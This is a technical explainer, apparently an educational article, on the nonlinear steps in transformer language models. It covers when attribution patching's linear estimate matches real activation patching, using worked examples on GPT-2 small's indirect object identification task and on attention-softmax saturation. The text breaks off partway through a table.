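# Sources of nonlinearity in transformers and when a linear approximation holds

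## The parts of a transformer and the five steps that are not linear

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly every large language model in use today is one. Decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models, take a stretch of text and assign a probability to each possible next piece. They compute these probabilities through a fixed series of arithmetic operations called the forward pass. Most of these operations are additions and multiplications by matrices of learned numbers. A few are nonlinear, and without them all the layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

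The difference matters in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations. They often need to know how changing one internal value would change the output. This is easy to calculate for a linear function, so a common shortcut is to treat the entire network as linear near one input. How well the shortcut works depends on the few steps that are not linear.

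### The forward pass in order

The notation here is close to that of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), which writes vectors as rows and leaves out bias terms (learned constants that some models add after a matrix product).

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). For each token, the network looks up a vector of $d$ numbers, which is a row of the embedding matrix $W_E$. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use for experiments, has $d = 768$ and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum, $x_i^0$, is the starting value of the residual stream at position $i$. The residual stream is the running vector to which every later layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer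 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network). Both blocks begin by normalising their input with LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

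Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ entries of $x$, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The divisor $\sigma(x)$ is the normalisation scale. The vector $\hat{x}_i$ is the normalised residual stream at position $i$ on entry to the attention block.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. The block consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head multiplies the normalised stream by three matrices of its own to get a query, a key and a value at every position:

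$$q_i = \hat{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = \hat{x}_j W_K, \qquad v_j = \hat{x}_j W_V$$

The attention score between position $i$ and an earlier (or the same) position $j$ is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length $d_k$. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}$$

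The weights are positive and sum to one over all positions up to $i$. Later positions get no share, since the network has to predict those tokens without access to them. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix, and the block adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream:

$$h_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O, \qquad x_i^{\mathrm{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{\mathrm{heads}} h_i$$

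The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, applies a function $g$ to every entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back:

$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}}) W_{\mathrm{in}}, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid}} + g(z_i) W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Each entry of $z_i$ is one neuron's pre-activation, and applying $g$ to it gives that neuron's post-activation. A layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. GPT-2 small, for example, has 3,072 neurons per layer. The classic choice of $g$ is GELU, a smooth curve.

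After the last layer $L$, the network normalises the residual stream at the final position $T$ once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is a vector of logits, one unnormalised score per vocabulary token, and a second softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$y = \mathrm{LN}(x_T^L) W_U, \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{y_t}}{\sum_{r} e^{y_r}}$$

Any intermediate value in this chain, from a single neuron to the whole residual stream at one position, is an activation.

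### Which steps are linear

A function $f$ is linear if $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$ and $f(cx) = c f(x)$ for every number $c$. Then $f(x + \delta) - f(x) = f(\delta)$, so a given change to the input has the same effect from any starting point. Adding a constant, such as $\beta$ in LayerNorm, breaks the definition but doesn't alter the effect of a change to the input, so we also call such steps linear here. A chain of linear steps is also linear.

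| Step | Operation | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | pick a row of $W_E$ for each token | yes |
| Mean-centring in LayerNorm | $x - \mu(x)$ | yes |
| Normalisation proper | divide by $\sigma(x)$ | no |
| Queries, keys and values | multiply by $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | yes |
| Attention scores | multiply query by key | no |
| Attention weights | softmax over scores | no |
| Weighted sum of values | multiply $a_{ij}$ by $v_j$ | no |
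| Head output, MLP input and output | multiply by $W_O$, $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ | yes |
| MLP activation function | apply $g$ to each pre-activation | no |
| Residual addition | add a block's output to the stream | yes |
| Unembedding | multiply by $W_U$ | yes |
| Output probabilities | softmax over logits | no |

Mean-centring is linear even though the mean depends on the input. As Elhage and colleagues note, it amounts to multiplication by a fixed matrix: $x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1} = x\,(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^\top\mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a row of ones. In layer normalization, only the division by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ breaks linearity. Doubling $x$ also doubles $\sigma(x)$, so the quotient stays the same, whereas the output of a linear function would double.

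Multiplication can also be nonlinear. Multiplying an activation by a learned matrix is linear because the matrix stays the same from one input to the next. In the attention scores and the weighted sum of values, both factors are activations, so doubling both quadruples the product. Such a product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either factor when the other is fixed. Elhage and colleagues use this property in a thought experiment. They imagine running a model without MLP layers once, recording its attention weights, and running it again with those weights fixed at the recorded values. Leaving LayerNorm aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The same method does not make MLP layers linear, because they apply GELU.

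### The list of five

The usual inventory of a transformer's nonlinear steps comes from Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 write-up of a project he had begun at the AI company Anthropic. He calls transformers "shockingly linear objects" and then names "five main sources" of nonlinearity:

1. The attention softmax converts a head's scores into shares of a fixed total, so that a higher score for one position takes weight away from the others.
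2. The multiplication of values by attention weights combines two quantities that both depend on the input.
3. The MLP activation function passes large positive pre-activations almost unchanged and flattens strongly negative ones to nearly zero.
4. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its own spread, which makes the effect of any addition depend on how large the rest of the stream is.
5. The output softmax turns logits into probabilities that must sum to one.

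The table above has six entries marked "no", one more than Nanda's list, because it counts the product of query and key separately. The list leaves this product implicit, presumably because it feeds into the softmax, though Nanda mentions the bilinearity of dot-product attention elsewhere in the post. The omission is harmless when only the query or only the key changes, because the score is linear in each. It matters more for changes to the residual stream early in the network, which can shift queries and keys together.

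Newer models keep the five steps but vary their form. Ferrando and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. Its normalisation, RMSNorm, skips the mean-centring and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation. For the MLP, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) lists the SiLU curve alongside GELU among the standard components.

Nanda claims that each of the five steps will generally be locally linear, meaning that it behaves like a straight line over a small enough change. He adds that a real intervention may be too large a change for this to hold, and he presents the claim as his current intuition, on which he would like more data. His experiments in the post cover a single task in GPT-2 small, so the claim was initially an argument from the shapes of the functions, with modest empirical support.

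### Activation patching

Most of these interventions are activation patching. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one detail, runs the model on both, and copies a single activation from the first run into the second to see how far the second run's output moves toward the first's.

The standard example is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to work out how GPT-2 small performs it. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They traced most of the behaviour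 to 26 attention heads. The task is still used as a benchmark, and in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of prompts right. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter test, since "Mary" can have a higher logit than "John" while a third word has a higher logit than both.

Nanda works through one patch in detail. The source run supplies the replacement value, and the base run receives it.

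- The source run has the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary".
- The base run has the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to" at the end, which calls for "John".
- The metric $M$, the single number he measures, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be negative in the base run and positive in the source run.

He first runs the source prompt and stores every activation. Then he starts the base run, lets it proceed normally up to a chosen layer, overwrites the residual stream at one position with the stored vector, and lets the remaining layers compute on from there. If the metric swings towards "Mary", the overwritten activation held information that was enough to change the answer. In symbols, with $a$ for the activation's value in the base run and $\delta$ for the step, the difference between its source and base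 values, the effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

where everything else about the base prompt stays the same.

Repeating this patch for every layer and position gives a map of its effects. In the early layers, the patch has an effect only at the second mention of a name, the one place where the prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token without passing through the words in between. Wang and colleagues had already found four heads in those layers that steer later heads away from the repeated name. The map shows where the information about the repeated name is, but not what the model computes with it. Nanda also warns that a single pair of prompts is noisy. "John" is the more common name, and a fixed bias favours it by about 1 logit, a third of the total difference of roughly 3. Running the pair in both directions and averaging the results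 cancels that bias.

Nanda calls his source prompt "clean" and his base prompt "corrupted". In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) patch in the opposite direction, from a "noise" source prompt into a clean base prompt. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but copying the correct run's activation into the wrong one tests whether that activation is sufficient for the right answer, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary.

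### Why researchers want a linear shortcut

Every patch requires a forward pass. The John and Mary prompt has 14 tokens, so mapping the residual stream at each layer and position in GPT-2 small takes 168 passes, and mapping every head at every position takes 2,016. Both take little compute. Patching single neurons takes about half a million passes, even for one short sentence in a very small model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and each node would need its own pass. Researchers also usually want an average over many prompt pairs, which multiplies the number of passes again.

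If the metric were a linear function of each activation, none of these passes would be necessary. The effect of a patch would equal the slope of the metric with respect to the activation, times the change in the activation. A single backward pass (the routine that computes derivatives during training) computes the slopes for all activations at once. Attribution patching uses this product as an estimate of the patch's effect, and it needs two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of the number of components. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small, on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000.

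*How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide for researchers, gives the idea some practical support by reporting that most patching effects are linear and additive when measured in logits. Still, the estimate has not replaced the real experiment. Zhang and Wang describe activation patching as the gold standard and the faster approximations as the way to screen a large model before researchers patch a short list of components directly. In this procedure the more serious error is a false negative, a component with a large true effect but an estimate near zero, because it never reaches the short list and nobody runs the patch that would expose the error.

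## What "locally linear" means and when an intervention breaks it

A function is locally linear around a point if its slope there predicts its response to small enough changes. Attribution patching assumes this of the whole network, treating the metric as a straight line in each activation, starting from the activation's value in the base run. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the network's real response follows that line over the length of one patch.

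### From a Taylor series to attribution patching

Take one activation with the value $a$ in the base run and leave the rest of the base prompt as it is. The metric $M$ is then a function of this activation alone, and a Taylor series expresses its value after a step $\delta$ as a sum of terms of rising order (with $a$ and $\delta$ as columns here):

$$M(a + \delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

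The gradient $\nabla M(a)$ holds one slope for each entry of the activation. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as the entries change. $\Phi(\delta)$ collects everything of third order and above. Dropping the last two terms leaves the attribution patching estimate of the true effect $\Delta$:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

For the output of one attention head in GPT-2 small, this means multiplying 768 slopes by 768 differences and adding up the products.

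The two forward passes, one per prompt, supply the differences. The backward pass runs from the metric in the base run back to the embeddings and computes the slope for every activation. One backward pass is enough for all components because every estimate starts from the same unmodified base run. Nanda notes that once the slopes are available, each further estimate needs only subtraction, multiplication and addition, with no more matrix products.

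Within a layer, the estimates also add up, though real effects may not. An attention layer's estimate is exactly the sum of its heads' estimates, and a head's estimate over the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position. Across layers, adding estimates can count the same effect twice. The output of a head in layer 7 is part of the input to a head in layer 8, so part of the earlier head's effect passes through the later one and is included in both estimates.

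### The size of the error

We can picture a patch as a path from the base value to the source value, with the metric equal to $M(a + t\delta)$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The true effect is the metric's average slope along this path. Attribution patching uses the slope at the start, so its error comes entirely from changes in slope along the path.

The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows how quickly this error grows. Its slope at $x = 1$ is 2.

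| Step from $x = 1$ | True change | Linear estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$ equals $\delta^2$ and is the whole error in both rows. The step in the second row is 20 times longer, so the error is 400 times larger.

Most functions also have a remainder. Zhang and Wang bound it by assuming that $H$ changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the path, which gives

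$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert \delta \rVert^3}{6}$$

Halving a step therefore halves the estimate, cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. Nobody knows $L_3$ exactly for a real network. Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points on each path, which can only underestimate it. The resulting bound still held for 82% of the component and prompt combinations they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

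The error relative to the estimate matters more than the absolute error. Zhang and Wang divide the curvature term by the estimate and use the result, $|\delta^\top H \delta| / (2|\hat{\Delta}|)$, as a reliability score. For $x^2$, the score is 0.05 for the short step and 1 for the long one. A score near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

### Having a slope, staying straight and being linear everywhere

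"Locally linear" can mean any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. The table shows how each applies to $x^2$ and to ReLU, an older activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and returns positive inputs unchanged.

| Claim | What it requires | $x^2$, from $x = 1$ | ReLU, from $z = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a derivative at the base point | The slope settles on one value as the step shrinks to zero | Yes, 2 | Yes, 0 |
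| Is nearly linear over the step | The slope stays close to its starting value all the way to the source point | For a step of 0.1, but not for 2 | Exactly, for a step of up to 1, but not for 3 |
| Is linear across all inputs | The slope is the same everywhere | No | No |

Attribution patching needs the middle claim. The first is much weaker, because a derivative describes what happens as a step shrinks towards zero. The two prompts determine the length of a patch, so a researcher can't shrink it without changing the experiment. A smooth function can still bend sharply between the base value and the source value.

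The last claim is much stronger than the method needs. The slope of $x^2$ is 2 at $x = 1$ and 20 at $x = 10$, yet the tangent line at either point predicts the effect of a 0.1 step well. Similarly, a network can respond almost linearly to a patch on each of a hundred prompts, with a different slope each time. The slopes from one base run then can't be reused for another, so attribution patching recomputes them for each run.

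The linear estimate also fails differently on ReLU than on a smooth curve. On a smooth curve, the error grows gradually, and the second derivative helps predict it. ReLU is piecewise linear, so the estimate is exact until the step crosses zero. From $z = -1$, a step of 3 raises the output by 2, while the estimate is 0. The second derivative at the base point is also 0, so the curvature term doesn't predict this error. Zhang and Wang's bound doesn't cover this case, since it requires the second derivatives to be continuous along the path.

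The linear assumption is older than transformers. According to *AttributionLab* (2023), Simonyan and colleagues were inspired by the piecewise linearity of ReLU in 2013 to treat an image model as linear and use the gradient of its output as a map of which pixels mattered. These maps looked noisy, and a later method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the image. If averaging cleans up the map, the gradient must vary a good deal between nearby inputs.

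### Saturation at the base point

An activation is saturated when the slope at its current value is near zero. Nanda's examples include an attention weight close to zero or one, and a neuron far down the negative tail of GELU. If the patch moves the activation out of the flat region, the true effect can be large while the estimate stays close to zero. *SAGE* (2024), a paper on evaluating sparse autoencoders (tools that break activations into simpler features), describes this weakness as a zero-gradient problem.

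The logistic function $f(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At $x = -5$ it is nearly flat, with a slope of about 0.0066. Moving from there to $x = 0$ raises the function by 0.493, but the linear estimate based on that slope is 0.033, about 15 times too small.

Adding the curvature term helps little here, because the curve is also nearly straight at that point. The term is about 0.082 and brings the estimate to 0.115, less than a quarter of the true change. Most of the error is in the remainder. The reliability score, about 2.5, does flag the problem, because even a small curvature term is large relative to a tiny linear estimate.

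### Overshoot

A linear approximation overshoots when the slope at the base point is steeper than the average slope over the step. This usually happens because the curve flattens as the activation enters a saturated region.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a clear case of a linear approximation failing in a real network. They estimated the effects of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. For an outlying edge with a very high estimate, they moved the activation gradually from the base value towards the source value and measured the metric along the way. The curve was concave, rising steeply at first and then levelling off, so extending its initial slope in a straight line overestimated the edge's effect.

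They also compared the estimates with real patches across many edges. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$). Because the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, they suggest that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is poor evidence for this, because estimates that are noisy but not inflated would give a similar line. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is about 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects had almost the same standard deviation.

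In an extreme form of overshoot, the response rises and then returns to where it began. Nanda saw signs of this in GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Their adjustments cancel out over the full step and the true effect is small, but the initial slope is not small. He counts this partly in the method's favour because it highlights a redundant head that activation patching would miss.

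### Interaction between inputs

Some effects appear only when two inputs change together. One example is $f(x, y) = xy$, with both inputs at 0 in the base run and at 1 in the source run. Changing either input alone has no effect, but changing both raises the function by 1. Both slopes at the base point are 0, so the linear estimate for the joint change is 0, which misses the interaction term of 1.

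In the John and Mary task, the heads that copy the right name into the answer depend on such a combination. Nanda describes their attention as roughly a logical AND. The query carries the information that John is the repeated name, the keys carry the positions of John and Mary, and the head needs both to attend to Mary. Patching the query alone works on his prompt pair because both prompts begin with the same names in the same places, so the keys are already right in the base run. The same patch would fail if the base prompt were about other people.

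Activation patching would fail there too if it replaced one component at a time. Nanda defends the linear estimate largely on these grounds, arguing that it mostly breaks where activation patching does too. His argument is good for interactions between separate components, but it doesn't extend to saturation or overshoot, where activation patching measures the effect correctly because it runs the real network over the full step.

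The defence also weakens when a single activation carries both inputs, as the residual stream at one position can. Overwriting the whole vector then changes $x$ and $y$ together and produces the full effect of 1, while the linear estimate is still 0. In the Taylor series, the off-diagonal entries of $H$ represent this interaction. In Nanda's tests on the John and Mary task, the estimates were poor for patches to the whole residual stream, which is consistent with this explanation.

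For patches to several components, Kramár and colleagues model the joint effect as the sum of the individual effects plus a constant for each pair. Zhang and Wang give the matching second-order terms, $\delta_i^\top H_{ij} \delta_j$, but leave them out of their own correction, which treats each component separately. These pairwise terms don't change a ranking of components by their individual effects, but they matter when a researcher adds up individual estimates to predict the joint effect of patching a group. The number of pairwise terms grows with the square of the number of components.

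Interactions are easier to handle once most of the relevant inputs are known. In the example above, setting $x$ to 1 in the base run gives $y$ a slope of 1, so the estimate for $y$ is exact. Nanda similarly suggests patching the already identified inputs into a network, recomputing the gradients and looking for the missing input.

### Which run supplies the gradient

The gradient always comes from the base run, so swapping the base and source runs changes the estimate. Nanda patches in the direction that *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls denoising, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, called noising, so their gradient comes from the clean run.

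The logistic function shows how much difference this can make.

| Base | Source | True change | Linear estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-5$ | $0$ | $+0.493$ | $+0.033$ | 15 times too small |
| $0$ | $-5$ | $-0.493$ | $-1.25$ | 2.5 times too large |
| $-5$ | $5$ | $+0.987$ | $+0.066$ | 15 times too small |
| $5$ | $-5$ | $-0.987$ | $-0.066$ | 15 times too small |

An intervention that leaves a flat region produces a false negative, because the starting slope is near zero and so the estimate is too. One that enters a flat region produces an overestimate, because the starting slope is steep and the estimate extends it past the point where the real curve levels off. A component missed in one direction may therefore stand out in the other. The last two rows are exceptions because both ends are flat and all the change happens in between, so neither direction gives a useful slope.

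Averaging the linear estimates from the two directions, after reversing the sign of one, removes the curvature error when the second derivative is constant. For $x^2$ between 1 and 3, the estimates are 4 and 12, and their average is the true change of 8. Using the slope at the midpoint also gives 8. Neither method is exact for $x^3$, whose second derivative varies. Over the same interval, the true change is 26, while the average gives 30 and the midpoint slope gives 24.

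That ratio of minus two is a standard result for approximating an integral. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which studies interventions along learned directions, derives the same leading-order ratio between base-point and midpoint gradients at a model's readout. The derived ratio applies to mirrored prompt sets, which presumably contain each pair in both directions. In a full network, the two directions don't trace exactly the same curve because the rest of each run comes from a different prompt. The true effects also differ, and the errors only partly cancel.

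### Why false negatives cost more

False negatives are a bigger problem than false positives in screening, because a component that is wrongly screened out doesn't get patched. If a researcher ranks all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by estimated effect and patches the top 20, an overestimated head wastes one forward pass, but finding an underestimated one could mean patching the other 124 as well. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge methods by how many forward passes it takes to confirm the components with the largest true effects, and they treat false positives as a minor problem.

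In Zhang and Wang's example from the John and Mary task, head 11 in layer 4 helps detect the repeated name and has the seventh-largest true effect of any head. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. A list of the top 20 heads by estimated effect would therefore omit it, even though the list would include 95% of the heads that belong there.

Errors of this kind may be concentrated in a few components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared estimates with exact effects in GPT-2 and found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. They also point out that a large effect doesn't imply a large error. Checking the components with the highest estimates works well when only a few exact measurements are possible, but it is likely to miss a component whose estimate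 is wrongly close to zero.

### The argument for a linear approximation

Nanda's case for treating the network as linear amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A patch makes a small change to one activation.
2. Each nonlinear step in the rest of the network is nearly straight over a change of that size.
3. The two prompts differ in one feature, so no important step depends on two inputs changing together.
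4. The metric therefore responds almost linearly to the patch.

Overshoot is mainly a problem for premise 1, because the slope is right at the starting point but the step is too long for it. Saturation is more of a problem for premise 2. A patch can be small compared with the rest of the residual stream and still move an attention weight or a neuron out of its flat region and into one where the slope may be many times steeper. These two premises can't really be checked separately, because whether a patch counts as small depends on how far each curve stays straight. Interaction breaks premise 3. Researchers can control this premise better than the others because they choose the prompts, but it is harder to guarantee for a large activation that carries many features.

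The three premises are also not enough to establish the conclusion. The effect of a patch in an early layer passes through many nonlinear steps before it reaches the metric, and small errors at each step could grow or cancel. Kramár and colleagues found false negatives that arise when a component's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its effect through later layers. A modest error in estimating either effect can then cancel most of the small net effect. The argument makes the approximation plausible but doesn't establish how accurate it is, which a 2025 survey cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* lists as an open problem.

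## The attention softmax

The softmax turns an attention head's scores into weights that sum to 1. Attribution patching replaces the softmax with a linear approximation, using its slope in the base run. This works well when the head spreads its attention over several tokens, but it can fail badly when one token gets nearly all of it.

### The derivative

Take one head at one query position, and write $s_j$ for its score on token $j$ and $p_j$ for the matching attention weight:

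$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}$$

A change in $s_j$ affects its own weight and the others differently. For $p_j$ itself, both the numerator and the denominator grow, and the quotient rule gives a slope of $p_j - p_j^2$. For any other weight $p_k$, only the denominator grows, which gives $-p_k p_j$. With $p$ as a column vector, the full set of slopes is the matrix

$$J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

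For weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.14 & -0.07 \\ -0.14 & 0.16 & -0.02 \\ -0.07 & -0.02 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first score by a small amount $\varepsilon$ increases the first weight by $0.21\varepsilon$ and reduces the second by $0.14\varepsilon$ and the third by $0.07\varepsilon$. The other weights fall in proportion to their size. Every column of the Jacobian sums to zero because the weights always total 1. The linearised weights therefore also total 1, although a single one can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Every row sums to zero because the weights depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged.

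### One weight and its own score

When a patch replaces the key at one position, the head's score changes only at that position. The score is linear in the key when the query is fixed, so a linear approximation gives the exact change in the score, and any error begins with the softmax.

Let $c = \log \sum_{k \ne j} e^{s_k}$, which combines all the other scores into one number. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{s_j}$ gives

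$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - c)}}$$

A token's attention weight $p_j$ is the logistic function, or sigmoid, of the gap between its score and the log-sum-exp of the other scores. The slope is $p_j(1 - p_j)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the weight is one half and approaches zero as the weight nears 0 or 1. The gap equals the log-odds of the weight, $\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$, so raising the token's score by $\delta$ with the other scores fixed adds exactly $\delta$ to the log-odds.

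| Base weight | Step in score | New weight | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0067 | +8 | 0.953 | +0.946 | +0.053 |
| 0.01 | +1 | 0.027 | +0.017 | +0.010 |
| 0.3 | +1.69 | 0.7 | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| 0.5 | +5 | 0.993 | +0.493 | +1.25 |
| 0.953 | −8 | 0.0067 | −0.946 | −0.36 |

In the first row, the base score is 5 below the rest, and the estimate misses almost the whole change. The third row also has a large change in weight, but the estimate is only 11% too low because the curve is nearly straight over that step, with a slope of 0.21 at both ends and 0.25 halfway. The linear estimate can therefore be fairly accurate even when attention changes a lot. In the fourth row, the estimate overshoots so far that it implies an attention weight of 1.75.

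The last row makes the same change as the first, but in the opposite direction. The linear estimate is still too small, but by a factor of 2.6 instead of 18, because the softmax is less saturated at a weight of 0.953 (a gap of 3) than at 0.0067 (a gap of −5).

The second derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. Dividing the curvature term by the linear estimate, as in Zhang and Wang's reliability score, gives

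$$\frac{|1 - 2p|\,|\delta|}{2}$$

When the attention weight is small, the ratio of the curvature term to the linear estimate is about half the step in the score. A step of 0.2 gives a curvature term about 10% as large as the estimate, and a step of 2 gives one about as large as the estimate. At a weight of one half, the curvature term is zero and the leading error is about $\delta^2/12$ of the estimate, or 8% for a step of 1. Whether a patch to a key is small enough for the linear estimate therefore depends mainly on how many units it moves the score. Each unit of increase multiplies the odds of attending to that token by about 2.7. A slight change to the key vector can still move the score a lot if the query vector is long and points in the direction of the change.

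### How far a score has to move

A token with a small weight $\alpha$ has log-odds of about $-\log(1/\alpha)$. To reach a weight of one half, its score has to rise by

$$\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \approx \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

This distance grows slowly as the weight shrinks, from 5 at a weight of 0.0067 to 6.9 at 0.001 and 13.8 at one in a million. If the step falls well short of this distance, the weight stays small and a linear estimate near zero has only a small error. A step that covers the distance moves half of the head's attention to the token, but the linear estimate of the change in weight is only $\alpha \log(1/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.001$, the estimate is 0.007 and the true change is 0.499.

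Attention heads often start where the softmax is nearly flat, because many put most of their weight on the first token of the text. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studies it in GPT-2. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.99 and 20 other tokens have 0.0005 each. The score of one of those tokens must then rise by 7.6 for it to receive half of the attention. If the head is idle like this in the base run but attends to a name in the source run, attribution patching is likely to miss the query or key that activates it. Patching in the opposite direction should work better, as long as the head's weight on the name is moderate. At a weight of 0.6, for example, the slope is 0.24, close to the maximum.

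### From weights to the head's output

The head's output, before the output matrix, is $o = \sum_k p_k v_k$. Using the softmax slopes, its derivative with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = p_j v_j - p_j \sum_k p_k v_k = p_j (v_j - o)$$

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for attributing a model's output to its components, derives the same expression to pass attributions back through queries and keys. The derivative vanishes in three cases:

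- The weight $p_j$ is close to 0, so the token contributes almost nothing to begin with.
- The weight is close to 1, so $o$ is already almost equal to $v_j$.
- The value $v_j$ equals the current output, so moving weight to this token makes no difference.

To compare this with the true change, let $o_{-j}$ be the average of the other values, weighted by their current shares. Then $v_j - o = (1 - p_j)(v_j - o_{-j})$. When only $s_j$ changes, the other tokens keep their proportions to one another, so $o_{-j}$ stays fixed. If the new weight is $p_j'$, the two results are

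$$\Delta o = (p_j' - p_j)(v_j - o_{-j}), \qquad \widehat{\Delta o} = p_j(1-p_j)\,\delta\,(v_j - o_{-j})$$

For a patch to one key, the estimated and true changes in output at each query position are multiples of the same vector. The linear estimate therefore gets the direction right, and any error is in the length. The ratio of the two lengths equals the ratio of the weight changes in the table above. The third case, where $v_j$ equals the average of the other values, causes no error here because the estimate and the true effect are both zero.

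However, a key patch affects more than one query position, because every later position can attend to the patched token, each with its own weight. The estimate may be accurate at a position with a weight of 0.3 but almost zero at one with a weight of 0.001.

A query patch changes all of the head's scores at that position together. If the score for token $k$ changes by $\delta_k$, and $\bar\delta = \sum_r p_r \delta_r$ is the weighted average of these changes, the first-order estimate is

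$$\widehat{\Delta o} = \sum_k p_k(\delta_k - \bar\delta)\,v_k$$

This is the covariance between the changes in score and the values, with the attention weights as probabilities. *Echo* (2026), which proposes a way for language models to recall earlier text without storing keys and values, derives the slope with respect to the query in matrix form, $\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} V^\top J K$, where the rows of $V$ and $K$ are the values and keys. When the softmax saturates, one weight approaches 1 and all the entries of $J$ approach zero, so the query gradient shrinks.

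Suppose a head gives 0.99 of its attention to Mary and 0.01 to John, and the source query reverses these weights. The gap between the scores changes by 9.2 and the weight on Mary falls by 0.98, but the linear estimate of that fall is 0.09. Swapping the base and source runs leaves the error just as large, because the head is equally saturated in both.

### Two keys that share the attention

Saturation makes the estimate wrong for a single score. The estimate can also be wrong when several tokens carry the same information, for example, when three tokens have values 1, 1 and 0 and the first two have high scores.

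| Scores | Weights | Output | Change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.997 | | |
| 0, 5, 0 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | 0.993 | −0.003 | −0.008 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.330 | −0.017 |

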